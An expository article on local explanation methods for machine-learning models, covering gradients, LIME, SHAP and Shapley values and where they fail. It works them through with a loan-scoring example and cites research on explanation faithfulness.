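# Local linear explanations of machine-learning models: what LIME and SHAP measure and where they fail

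## Models, slopes and straight-line fits

A local linear explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves near one particular input. It gives each part of the input a number that represents that part's influence on the model's output. People use these explanations because most modern models are too large to read. A system that scores loan applications may combine thousands of small decision rules, and an engineer who printed them all would still not see why one applicant scored badly. The two best-known methods for producing these explanations are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017, and researchers still disagree about what the numbers mean.

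### A loan model

Suppose a lender scores every applicant with one formula:

score = 100 − 100 × (debt ÷ income) + 2 × (years of credit history)

Debt and income are in thousands of dollars, and the lender grants a loan at 70 points or more. The formula is the *model*, a function f that turns an input into a number. Real lenders rarely write such a function by hand. A computer finds it from the records of past loans, in a process called training. Income, debt and years of history are the model's *features*. One applicant earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has five years of credit history. The model's output for this applicant, its *prediction*, is 100 − 50 + 10 = 60, so the lender refuses the loan.

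In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must explain why. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the rule on refusals, requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons and to describe accurately the factors it scored. The comment adds that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

Anyone can work out the reasons from a three-term formula. But lenders have begun to use models that nobody can work through this way (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*), and some firms propose to generate the notices with explanation algorithms. The person facing a prediction wants to know "which features mattered, and by how much?" (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). An *attribution* is an answer that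 gives each feature one number.

### The gradient and the Jacobian

The simplest way to get such numbers is to nudge one feature and watch the score. If the applicant earned $41,000 instead of $40,000, the score would rise from 60 to about 61.2. For smaller and smaller nudges, the rise per thousand dollars settles at 1.25 points, and that is the slope of the score with respect to income at this applicant. The slope for debt is −2.5 points per thousand dollars, and the slope for credit history is 2 points per year. The list (1.25, −2.5, 2) is the *gradient* of the model at this input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) writes the idea as

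f(x + δeᵢ) − f(x) ≈ δ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where x is the input, δ is a tiny change, eᵢ marks feature i as the one that changes, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope for that feature.

The approximation holds only for small changes. Based on the slope, doubling income to $80,000 should add 50 points, but it adds only 25 because each additional thousand dollars adds less than the one before. The gradient also differs between applicants. For someone with the same debt and an income of $100,000, the income slope is only 0.2. The exception is credit history, whose term in the formula is *linear*, so each year adds two points for every applicant.

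Many models have several outputs. Suppose the lender's model also computes the largest loan on offer, as half of income minus a quarter of debt. That output has its own gradient, (0.5, −0.25, 0). Stacking the two gradients as rows gives a table with two rows and three columns, called the *Jacobian*. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations for a chaotic flow. The network had three present values as inputs and three future values as outputs, so its Jacobian was three by three. They computed explanations for each output separately. This takes a lot of computation when a model has many outputs, and many studies in the earth sciences instead combine the outputs into one number, such as a sum or a regional average, and take the gradient of that.

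In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient itself as an explanation. For their main test, which came from drug discovery, they trained a model to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. They then took the gradient of the predicted probability at each of 4,512 test compounds. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures were dangerous and five were protective. In a ranking by average slope, nine of the ten dangerous ones were near the top, and the five protective ones averaged 138th place out of 142.

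The result for steroids better shows why a *local* explanation is useful. Epoxide groups make most compounds more likely to cause mutations, and almost all the non-steroids that contained one had a positive slope for it. For almost all the steroids, the slope was slightly negative. Toxicologists had established in the 1980s that steroids are immune to this effect, but a single ranking for the whole data set would have hidden the exception. The agreement with chemistry is evidence for both the model and the gradients, since a fault in either would probably have prevented it.

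### Fitting a line to points

Gradients are not always available or useful. An outsider may be able to query a model without seeing its formula, and the output of a model built from decision trees changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The alternative is to run the model on several altered inputs and fit a straight line to the results.

With the applicant's debt and history held fixed, incomes of 30, 40 and 50 thousand dollars give scores of 43.3, 60 and 70. No straight line passes through all three points. The standard way to choose a line is *least squares*, which picks the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical misses. Squaring stops misses above and below the line from cancelling, and it makes one large miss count for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Here the best line rises by 1.33 points per thousand dollars. It passes 2.2 points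 below the middle score and 1.1 points above each of the outer two, so its squared misses total 7.4. A line through the applicant's own score with the gradient's slope of 1.25 has a total of 23.6.

The fitted slope differs from the gradient by an amount that depends on the spread of the altered inputs. With incomes of 39, 40 and 41, the fitted slope is 1.251, almost equal to the gradient. With incomes of 20, 40 and 60, it is 1.67. When several features vary at once, the same procedure gives one weight per feature plus a constant. An analyst can also make some points count more in the fit, such as those closest to the applicant.

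The fitted line is an example of a *surrogate*, a simple model that approximates a complex one. Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, distinguish global surrogates, which approximate a model everywhere, from local ones, which only have to match it around a single input. A local surrogate can be very crude and still be accurate near that input, but it holds for only one applicant.

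### Slope and contribution

A refused applicant may want to know what to change, or what made the score so low. The gradient is relevant to the first question. The second requires a *contribution*, the amount of this prediction that is due to a given feature, and measuring a contribution requires something to compare the applicant with. We can use a typical successful borrower who earns $50,000, owes $20,000 and has twelve years of history. The model gives that borrower 84 points, 24 more than the applicant.

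| Feature | Applicant | Successful borrower | Slope at the applicant | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $50,000 | +1.25 points per $1,000 | −10 points |
| Debt | $20,000 | $20,000 | −2.5 points per $1,000 | 0 points |
| Credit history | 5 years | 12 years | +2 points per year | −14 points |

Debt contributes nothing to the gap because the two people owe the same amount. Yet paying off $4,000 of debt would raise the applicant's score to exactly 70 points, enough to get the loan. Credit history contributes most, but the applicant can only improve it by waiting. Both columns are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will be misled.

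*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that a slope is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in units of output. Slopes in different units cannot be properly ranked. Measuring debt in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, for example, changes its slope from −2.5 to −0.0025 without changing the model. The paper gives the example of the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) with both inputs at zero. The slopes are 1 and 0, which suggests that only x₁ matters, but the output is 1 and all of it comes from cos(x₂).

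In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the average value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives this formula on the assumption that the features are independent. With the successful borrower in place of the average, the credit-history contribution is 2 × (5 − 12) = −14. Even in a linear model, ranking features by contribution can give a different order from ranking them by weight. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments, one that returns $1.05 per dollar and one that returns $10. An investor with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first, but the next dollar should go into the second because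 it returns more per dollar.

Unlike slopes, contributions depend on a choice of comparison. The CFPB commentary accepts at least two. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The same refusal can therefore yield different reasons. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares an applicant with people who passed. It swaps the applicant's details into the record of a passing applicant, one block at a time, and averages the effect of each block over the possible orders of swapping.

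The other complication is that features can act jointly. Shanklin and colleagues describe a model in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A rule that splits the joint effect equally assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either item on the notice. If the lender had misrecorded the credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Measuring each feature by the effect of correcting it alone does not solve the problem, because when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing and both are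 assigned zero.

Slopes can also fail to show that a feature matters, as Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged. An input in the middle of its class, where the predicted probability peaks, has a gradient of zero, even if a single feature determines its class.

Slopes and contributions also differ widely in trained networks, not only in constructed cases like these. In the Lorenz forecaster, Higgs and colleagues compared slopes with simple measures of contribution, such as slope times input value, and found almost no correlation (−0.08 to 0.02). When they ignored the signs and compared only the sizes, the correlation rose to at most 0.35. The network forecast almost perfectly, so a poor model does not explain the gap. A cleverer method will not close it either. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) contains a proof that no map with one number per feature can,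 in general, satisfy both a local requirement tied to the slopes and a global requirement that the numbers account for the output.

### From gradients to LIME and SHAP

Both kinds of explanation predate LIME and SHAP. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko explained single predictions by leaving features out and recording the change, and the gradient proposal followed a year later. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs nothing from a model except its outputs and so works on any model. In a test on product-review classifiers that used at most ten words per review, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered, far more than a gradient method did. However, the gradients came from an imitation of the classifier, which probably explains the gradient method's lower score. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee showed that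 LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature present. They argued that only one way of setting those numbers meets three reasonable conditions, and they named the result SHAP.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many altered copies of an input and runs the model on each. It then fits a small linear surrogate to the results by weighted least squares, with more weight on the copies closest to the original, and presents the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

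SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each feature's share is the change in the prediction when that feature is added to those already included, averaged over every order in which the features can be added.

LIME and SHAP can rank features differently for the same loans. In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the two methods shared eight of their ten highest-ranked features overall, but in a different order. The feature LIME ranked first, whether the applicant owns a home, came eleventh under SHAP.

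Whether that counts as an error depends on what the weights are for. Some researchers regard them as describing the straight-line function that best fits the model near one input. Others regard them as a fair division of the prediction among the features. Sceptics think that, either way, people can learn little about a complex model from a single number per feature.

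## The view that an explanation is the best linear fit around one input

The main attraction of treating an explanation as the best linear fit is that anyone can check it by running the model on altered inputs and comparing its outputs with those of the linear function. The larger the differences, the less one can trust the weights.

### The definition

Call the explained input x₀ and write δ for an alteration to it, a list with one change per feature. The *neighbourhood* is the probability distribution that generates the alterations. Assume that the changes to each feature average zero, and call their typical size the *perturbation radius*, σ. The *best linear fit* consists of the constant b and the weights w that minimise

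E[(f(x₀ + δ) − b − w·δ)²]

where E is the average over the neighbourhood and w·δ is the sum of each weight times the change in its feature. This is the least-squares method from the loan example, with a whole distribution in place of three altered applicants.

Statisticians have long fitted local lines to scattered data. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* that statisticians use each line only at the centre of its neighbourhood, and that their theory shrinks the neighbourhood as the data accumulate. A local explanation, by contrast, has to hold across its whole neighbourhood, and it has to match the trained model even where the model is wrong about the world.

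To find b and w, set the derivatives of the average squared miss to zero. For b this gives E[f(x₀ + δ)], because w·δ averages zero. The constant is therefore the model's average output over the neighbourhood, which usually differs from its output at x₀. For w it gives

E[δδᵀ] w = E[δ f(x₀ + δ)]

where δδᵀ is the table of products of every pair of changes. Since the changes average zero, these two averages are covariances, which measure how far two quantities vary together. So

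w = Cov(δ)⁻¹ Cov(δ, f(x₀ + δ))

The first factor is the inverse of a matrix and acts like division. If the changes to different features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, σ², each weight is the covariance of its feature with the output, divided by σ². For the loan applicant with incomes of 30, 40 and 50 thousand dollars, the covariance of income with the score is 88.9 and the variance of income is 66.7, which gives the slope found earlier, 1.33. The constant is 57.8, although the applicant's own score is 60. If an analyst instead raised income and debt together, the inverse matrix would separate their effects, so income's weight would not change merely because debt moved with it.

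### The fit as an average gradient

If the alterations follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and the model is differentiable, the weights w equal the average of the model's gradient over the neighbourhood.

The result that connects the two is *Stein's lemma*. With one feature, the bell curve p(δ) has the slope p′(δ) = −(δ/σ²) p(δ), so

E[δ f(x₀ + δ)] = ∫ δ f(x₀ + δ) p(δ) dδ = −σ² ∫ f(x₀ + δ) p′(δ) dδ

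Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to f and removes the minus sign, which leaves σ² E[f′(x₀ + δ)]. Dividing by the variance, σ², gives the average slope. The same argument works for several features.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, used this lemma to show that two methods, *SmoothGrad* and *C-LIME*, have the same expected result when they use the same Gaussian distribution. SmoothGrad adds random noise to an input many times and averages the gradients at the noisy copies. Daniel Smilkov and colleagues proposed it in 2017 to steady the gradients of image classifiers, which can fluctuate sharply between almost identical images. C-LIME is a simplified LIME for continuous features. It draws altered copies of the input from a Gaussian, weights them equally and fits a linear function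 to the model's outputs by least squares. Because C-LIME needs only those outputs, someone who can't see inside the model can use it to estimate the average gradient.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the equality of the two explanations on small neural networks trained on three data sets, including records of 10,503 Polish companies and 12,330 online shopping sessions. The average difference between the explanations fell as the number of altered copies rose, and about 100 copies were enough for close agreement. Their theoretical bound required far more. It also implied that very small neighbourhoods would need more copies than larger ones, but in the experiments they needed fewer. This is probably because least squares recovers an exactly linear function from a handful of points, and a smooth model is closer to linear in a smaller neighbourhood.

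The same work shows that a larger radius σ makes explanations more stable. For a model with bounded gradients, the explanations of two nearby inputs differ by at most an amount proportional to the distance between them and inversely proportional to σ. Some versions of LIME also penalize large weights. With equal, uncorrelated changes, this penalty replaces the divisor σ² with σ² + λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ stays fixed while the neighbourhood shrinks, the weights go to zero regardless of the model's gradient.

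The equality between C-LIME and SmoothGrad also depends on differentiability. Agarwal and colleagues require only that the derivatives exist almost everywhere, which is too weak. A model whose output changes in steps meets this condition, but its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so SmoothGrad returns zero while C-LIME's linear fit reflects the steps.

Other distributions give a different average. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) derives the best weights for any distribution whose covariance matrix has an inverse. With one feature, the formula averages the slopes of the straight lines from the model's output at x₀ to its output at each altered input, weighting each slope by the squared size of the change. For the loan applicant, the line to an income of 30 has a slope of 1.67 and the line to 50 has a slope of 1.00, which average to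 1.33 again. The largest changes in a neighbourhood therefore have the most influence on the fit.

Sarpong and Commey note that SmoothGrad's weights, which are averaged gradients, are the exact gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each input is the original model's average output over the neighbourhood. This holds only if the original model's gradient does not grow too fast. Some versions of SmoothGrad average the absolute values of the slopes, and the result is not the gradient of any blurred model.

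### Shrinking the neighbourhood

If the model is differentiable at x₀, the weights tend to the gradient as σ goes to zero. The alterations need not be Gaussian. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) states the limit for any continuous distribution that concentrates on the explained input.

For Gaussian alterations and a smooth model, it is also possible to say how far the weights are from the gradient at a small radius. Expand the slope for feature i around x₀ and average over the neighbourhood. The terms in single changes cancel, and so do the products of changes to different features. The squared changes average σ² and remain, so that

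wᵢ ≈ ∂ᵢf(x₀) + (σ²/2) × Δ(∂ᵢf)(x₀)

where ∂ᵢf is the slope for feature i and Δ stands for the sum of the second derivatives with respect to every feature. The correction is large where the slope itself curves strongly. Since it depends on σ², halving the radius cuts it to a quarter.

*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) describes SmoothGrad's output as approximately the ordinary gradient plus a series of higher derivatives and powers of the noise level, and therefore disputes that the method smooths the gradient. But expanding the gradient of the blurred model produces the same series, so both descriptions are correct for a sufficiently smooth model.

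For a model with several outputs, the best linear fit can be found for each output separately, because the total squared error is the sum of the outputs' squared errors and each output has its own weights. The weights, arranged with one row per output, approach the Jacobian as the neighbourhood shrinks. In the loan example, the weights for the largest loan on offer are the same at any radius because that output is linear, but the income weight for the score varies with the radius.

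### Two worked examples

The *share explained*, R², measures how good the best linear fit is. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the model's output over the neighbourhood. A value of 1 means the line matches the model exactly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. In the loan applicant example, with incomes of 30, 40 and 50, R² is 0.98.

Take f(x) = x³ at x₀ = 1, with Gaussian alterations. The slope of x³ is 3x², and its average over the neighbourhood is 3E[(1 + δ)²] = 3 + 3σ². The correction formula is exact in this case because x³ has no derivatives beyond the third. Next take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). An alteration turns the output into

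(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) = 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₁δ₂

If the two changes are independent, the best linear fit is 1 + δ₁ + δ₂, which omits only the product term δ₁δ₂. The linear part has variance 2σ² and the product term has variance σ⁴, so R² = 2/(2 + σ²).

| σ | Slope of x³ at 1 | R² for x³ | Slopes of x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | R² for x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.03 | 0.98 | 1 and 1 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.74 | 1 and 1 | 0.89 |
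| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 1 and 1 | 0.67 |

For the cubic, the slope doubles from its limit of 3 as σ rises to 1, and an analyst comparing the two ends of that range would probably notice that something was wrong. The problem is harder to notice for the product, because its slopes are the same at every radius even as the line captures less of the model's behavior. An analyst could mistake the stable slopes for a sign of reliability, and would need to check R² to see that the fit is getting worse.

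The linear fit fails completely for the product at (0, 0). The output is δ₁δ₂, which is positive when the changes have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. These cases cancel, so both slopes and R² are zero at every radius. Correlated Gaussian changes also give zero slopes. The two features fully determine the output, but only through their interaction, and a linear function has no term for that. Someone who saw only the weights would conclude that neither feature mattered. Averaging the absolute values of the product's own slopes at points around the input would give each feature a score of about 0.8σ, which would show that both matter but not in which direction.

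The cubic also shows why one might prefer the best fit to the plain gradient. At σ = 1, the average squared error is 42 for the tangent at x₀ and 24 for the best line. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) estimates what fraction of the noisy copies of an input a classifier would give the same label. Counting directly took around 10,000 copies per input for the small image classifiers in the study, whereas a linear approximation to the classifier gives the fraction by formula. The gradient-based approximation was reliable only for small noise, so the paper also develops an estimator from the least-squares fit, which remains reliable for larger noise.

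How well a line fits a trained model depends heavily on the type of model. Gaudel and colleagues measured R² for linear fits over continuous neighbourhoods, using the radius that gave each model the highest average. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve, scored 1.00 on both of their tabular data sets. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 0.97 on diabetes data and 0.79 on data about criminal defendants. Two larger networks for images scored between 0.56 and 0.84, and random forests, which average many decision trees, scored 0.62 and 0.30. Choosing the best radius raises these scores, but the researchers also limited most of the fits to between three and ten features, which lowers them. In the time-series tests where they knew which parts of the input a model relied on, the fits with the highest R² were also the best at finding those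 parts, so R² seems to be a useful guide when those parts are unknown.

### Eight methods as one

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) makes the fullest case that the definition applies beyond C-LIME and SmoothGrad. It shows that eight popular methods perform the same task, which it calls *local function approximation*. Some of these methods average gradients, some delete features and some come from game theory, and they often disagree about the same prediction.

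In this framework, the user chooses a class of simple functions, such as linear ones, a neighbourhood, whether alterations are added to the input or multiplied by it, and a *loss*, which measures the mismatch between the simple function and the model. The explanation is the simple function with the lowest average loss. The loss must be zero if and only if the two functions agree over the whole neighbourhood. If the loss compares gradients, the functions may still differ by a constant.

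The eight methods need only two losses, the squared difference between outputs, as in the definition above, and the squared difference between gradients. A linear function has the same gradient w everywhere, and the w with the smallest average squared distance from a set of gradients is their mean. Matching gradients over Gaussian noise therefore gives SmoothGrad exactly, even with few noisy copies of the input, while matching outputs gives it only on average over many copies.

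| Method | Altered copies | What the linear function matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Gradient | Input plus Gaussian noise, with σ going to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | Input multiplied by a number approaching 1 | Gradients |
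| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight on copies near the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with weights from the Shapley value | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Changes in output |

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from zero to the input and multiplies the result by the input. KernelSHAP computes SHAP values by weighted regression.

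Other researchers have reached similar results in different ways, so the structure these methods share is unlikely to be just a product of one paper's definitions. Yeh and colleagues had already derived the gradient, occlusion and the Shapley value from a single squared-error measure by changing only how the input is altered. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) later introduced a framework that covers KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad, the gradient, LIME and two LIME variants.

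Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, FullGrad and several other methods from the framework, because their results either depend too little on the model or can differ between two programs that compute the same function. They also concede that LIME does not strictly approximate a model with continuous inputs, because it fits a function of on-off switches to that model.

### No fit is best everywhere

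Han and colleagues use the framework to prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all the model's possible inputs. However accurate a linear explanation is in one neighbourhood of an input, its largest error is at least d in some other neighbourhood of that input.

To prove this, we find the input where the explanation's error is largest. That error is at least d, because no linear function has a smaller worst-case error. We then take the line segment from x₀ to that input as the new neighbourhood. For example, the tangent to x³ at x = 1 is 3x − 2. It is excellent between 0.9 and 1.1, but at x = 3 it gives 7 while the cubic gives 27, so it fits badly on the segment from 1 to 3.

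The theorem applies to every kind of model and input, but it is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the largest error, so a single bad input is enough, even one that resembles no real applicant. It rules out an explanation that is best in every neighbourhood, but one still has to check each model to find out whether two sensible neighbourhoods lead to different explanations.

When the model is itself linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. Han and colleagues use this case to test explanation methods. A method passes if it returns the model's own weights when the model belongs to the same class as the explanation, which they call *model recovery*. With continuous features, the methods that add noise pass, but the other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For the largest loan offered to the applicant, they would return 20 for income and −5 for debt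 instead of the formula's weights of 0.5 and −0.25.

The second pair of numbers fails the test, but it is a correct list of contributions, measured from zero, and a refused applicant may want contributions. The test favours slopes because it is based on the assumption that an explanation should reproduce the model as a function, and someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the result. The paper shows that a small change to the loss, dropping the multiplication by the input, would let Integrated Gradients pass. The ranking also depends on the data. If the features are binary, gradients have no meaning between the two values, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion are the methods that recover the model. For features with several separate values, such as a number of children, none of the eight methods is guaranteed to recover it.

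### The experiments

Han and colleagues tested these claims on two data sets. One held 2,938 records of life expectancy by country and year, with 20 features, and the other held 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features. They trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers, on each data set. They then explained the predictions for 100 randomly chosen test inputs, using 1,000 altered copies for each method that needed them.

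The first experiment compared seven methods from a standard software library with the fits that the theory assigned to them. Each method's results were closest to those of its assigned fit. SmoothGrad and the gradient gave similar explanations, and the other five methods formed a second group. For the linear regression, SmoothGrad and the gradient recovered the model's weights, while the second group recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs.

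These results confirm the algebra, but on easy cases. The neural networks were barely more accurate than the simple models, predicting 75% of credit outcomes correctly against 74%, which suggests that the networks had learned nearly linear relationships. That may partly explain why SmoothGrad was close to the gradient. The two would probably differ more on a model with strong curvature, as they do for the cubic.

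A common way to judge an explanation is to alter the features it ranks lowest and check that the prediction hardly changes. Han and colleagues did this in two ways, by setting the features to zero and by adding Gaussian noise to them. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when noise was added. In each case, the methods that did best were those whose own neighbourhoods most resembled the test. A benchmark that deletes features will therefore tend to favour methods that delete features, and readers can learn little from a published ranking of explanation methods unless they know how the inputs were altered.

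### Who chooses the neighbourhood

An obvious objection to this view is that it leaves the most important choice open. If every method is right in its own neighbourhood, a person with two conflicting explanations of one refusal knows why they conflict but not which one to use.

Han and colleagues reply that the user must state the neighbourhood, and that looking for the best explanation without one is "futile". Once the user has specified the neighbourhood, the loss and the class of simple functions, the best explanation is the fit those choices determine. This is mathematically correct. How much income matters to a score depends on which changes in income are considered, just as a car's average speed depends on the stretch of road. Requiring the user to state the neighbourhood also turns an argument about methods into one about purposes, which a lender and an applicant are better placed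 to have.

But the reply requires the user to choose a probability distribution over altered inputs, and few applicants could do that for their own data. The usual default, Gaussian noise, is a poor choice. Li and colleagues observe that it ignores the dependencies between features, so it can produce many inputs unlike any in the real data. Models often behave erratically on such inputs, and including them in the fit may make the explanation less accurate on realistic ones. Li and colleagues propose a measure that scores each explanation on real inputs near the one it explains. GLIME lets the user choose a distribution to suit the case, though Tan and colleagues cannot say in general which one to choose.

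The choice of linear approximation may make little difference for some purposes. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) studies changes that would reverse a model's decision even if the model itself later changed somewhat. Its method starts from a linear approximation to the model, and in its experiments, replacing LIME's approximation with SmoothGrad's barely altered the "price" of those changes. This result covers only one application and does not show that the two approximations' individual weights agreed.

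When the choice of neighbourhood matters, an explanation should at least include the neighbourhood and the R² of the fit. Widening the range of the loan applicant's altered incomes from $30,000–$50,000 to $20,000–$60,000 raises the income weight from 1.33 to 1.67 and lowers R² from 0.98 to 0.92. An applicant who hopes for a modest raise should use the lower weight.

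## The view that an explanation is a fair division of the prediction

The weights of a best linear fit are slopes, and they need not add up to the difference between two scores. The second view requires an explanation to account for the whole difference. It treats the features as a team that produced the prediction together, and the explanation as a fair division of the result among them.

### The Shapley value

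In game theory, the members of a team are *players*, any subset of them is a *coalition*, and a *value function* v states what each coalition would earn on its own. The rule that SHAP borrows, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s, averages the change in earnings that each player brings over every possible order of joining. For player i this gives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

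where d is the number of players and the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

We can apply the rule to the loan applicant, who earns $40,000, owes $20,000, has five years of credit history and scores 60. We compare the applicant with a borrower who earns $50,000, owes $10,000, has ten years of history and scores 100. The features are the players, and the value of a coalition is the change in the borrower's score when we copy the applicant's figures for the features in that coalition into the borrower's record.

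| Features copied from the applicant | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Income | 95 | −5 |
| Debt | 80 | −20 |
| History | 90 | −10 |
| Income and debt | 70 | −30 |
| Income and history | 85 | −15 |
| Debt and history | 70 | −30 |
| All three | 60 | −40 |

Copying the income lowers the prediction by 5 points if the debt is still the borrower's and by 10 if it is already the applicant's, because a lower income matters more when the debt is larger. Each case covers half of the orders, so income's share is the average, −7.5. Copying the debt lowers the prediction by 20 or 25 points, so its share is −22.5. Copying the history always lowers it by 10, so its share is −10. The three shares add up to −40, the whole gap.

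Only this rule satisfies all four of the following axioms. The shares must add up to the total (*efficiency*). Two players who make the same difference to every coalition must receive the same share (*symmetry*). A player who never makes a difference must receive nothing (*dummy*). If two games are added, each player's share in the combined game must equal the sum of that player's shares in the two games (*additivity*).

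Only one rule meets all four axioms because any game is a sum of simple games, in each of which one group produces a fixed amount only when all its members are present. In a simple game, the dummy axiom gives outsiders nothing, symmetry gives the members equal shares, and efficiency fixes the total. Additivity then requires adding up each player's shares across the simple games. The loan example consists of four simple games: −5 for income, −20 for debt, −10 for history, and another −5 that income and debt produce only together. Splitting that last amount equally between income and debt gives the shares above.

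Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Without additivity, a rule that split the 40 points equally among all the features that matter would also satisfy the axioms. Income, debt and history would each get −13.3, and nobody could tell from the result that debt lowered the prediction most.

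### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee replace the single borrower with an average over many inputs. In SHAP, the value of a coalition is the model's expected output when only the features in that coalition are known:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

With no features known, this is the average prediction. With all of them known, it is f(x), the prediction to be explained. The attributions therefore satisfy

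f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for these numbers is that no others meet three conditions. *Local accuracy* requires the attributions and the constant to add up to the prediction. *Missingness* requires a feature that is absent from the input to get zero. *Consistency* requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its attribution is at least as high in the first model. The proof rests on a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young, which showed that a condition like consistency can replace additivity. This strengthens the case for SHAP, since it would be odd for a feature to matter more in a model and get less credit.

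The theorem does need symmetry, though Lundberg and Lee describe it as redundant. Suppose we always copy the loan features in the order income, debt, history, and attribute to each feature the change it makes. The results are −5, −25 and −10. This method meets all three conditions for any model, but these numbers are not the Shapley values. Few people would object to adding symmetry to the list, though Kumar and colleagues describe a 2019 proposal that deliberately drops it so that causes can come before their effects.

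The axioms also select a unique division only for a given value function, and they do not determine which value function to use. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two main ways of filling in unknown features, with or without taking the known ones into account, give the same expected outputs only when the features are independent.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit. In one story, a patient's sickness score was 5 with a fever or a cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and participants had to explain a score of 2. The Shapley value gives each symptom 1. In another, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earned a dollar for each correct answer by its best member, $5 in total. The Shapley value gives them $3, $2 and nothing. The most common answers, among 30 people for the first story and 52 for the second, agreed much better with SHAP than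 with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. This is evidence that the Shapley value matches ordinary ideas about sharing credit. But the participants were told to share credit, so the test could not show whether people want an explanation to do that.

### The same numbers from a regression

The averaging formula looks nothing like a linear fit, but a weighted regression gives the same numbers. Describe each coalition by a row of on-off switches, one per feature, and fit a linear function of the switches to the coalition values by least squares. Lundberg and Lee showed that the fitted weights are the Shapley values if each coalition of k features out of d has the weight

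(d − 1) ÷ [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. This weighting is the *Shapley kernel*, and the method that uses it is KernelSHAP. For the empty coalition and the full one, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The fit must therefore match the average prediction and the explained prediction exactly.

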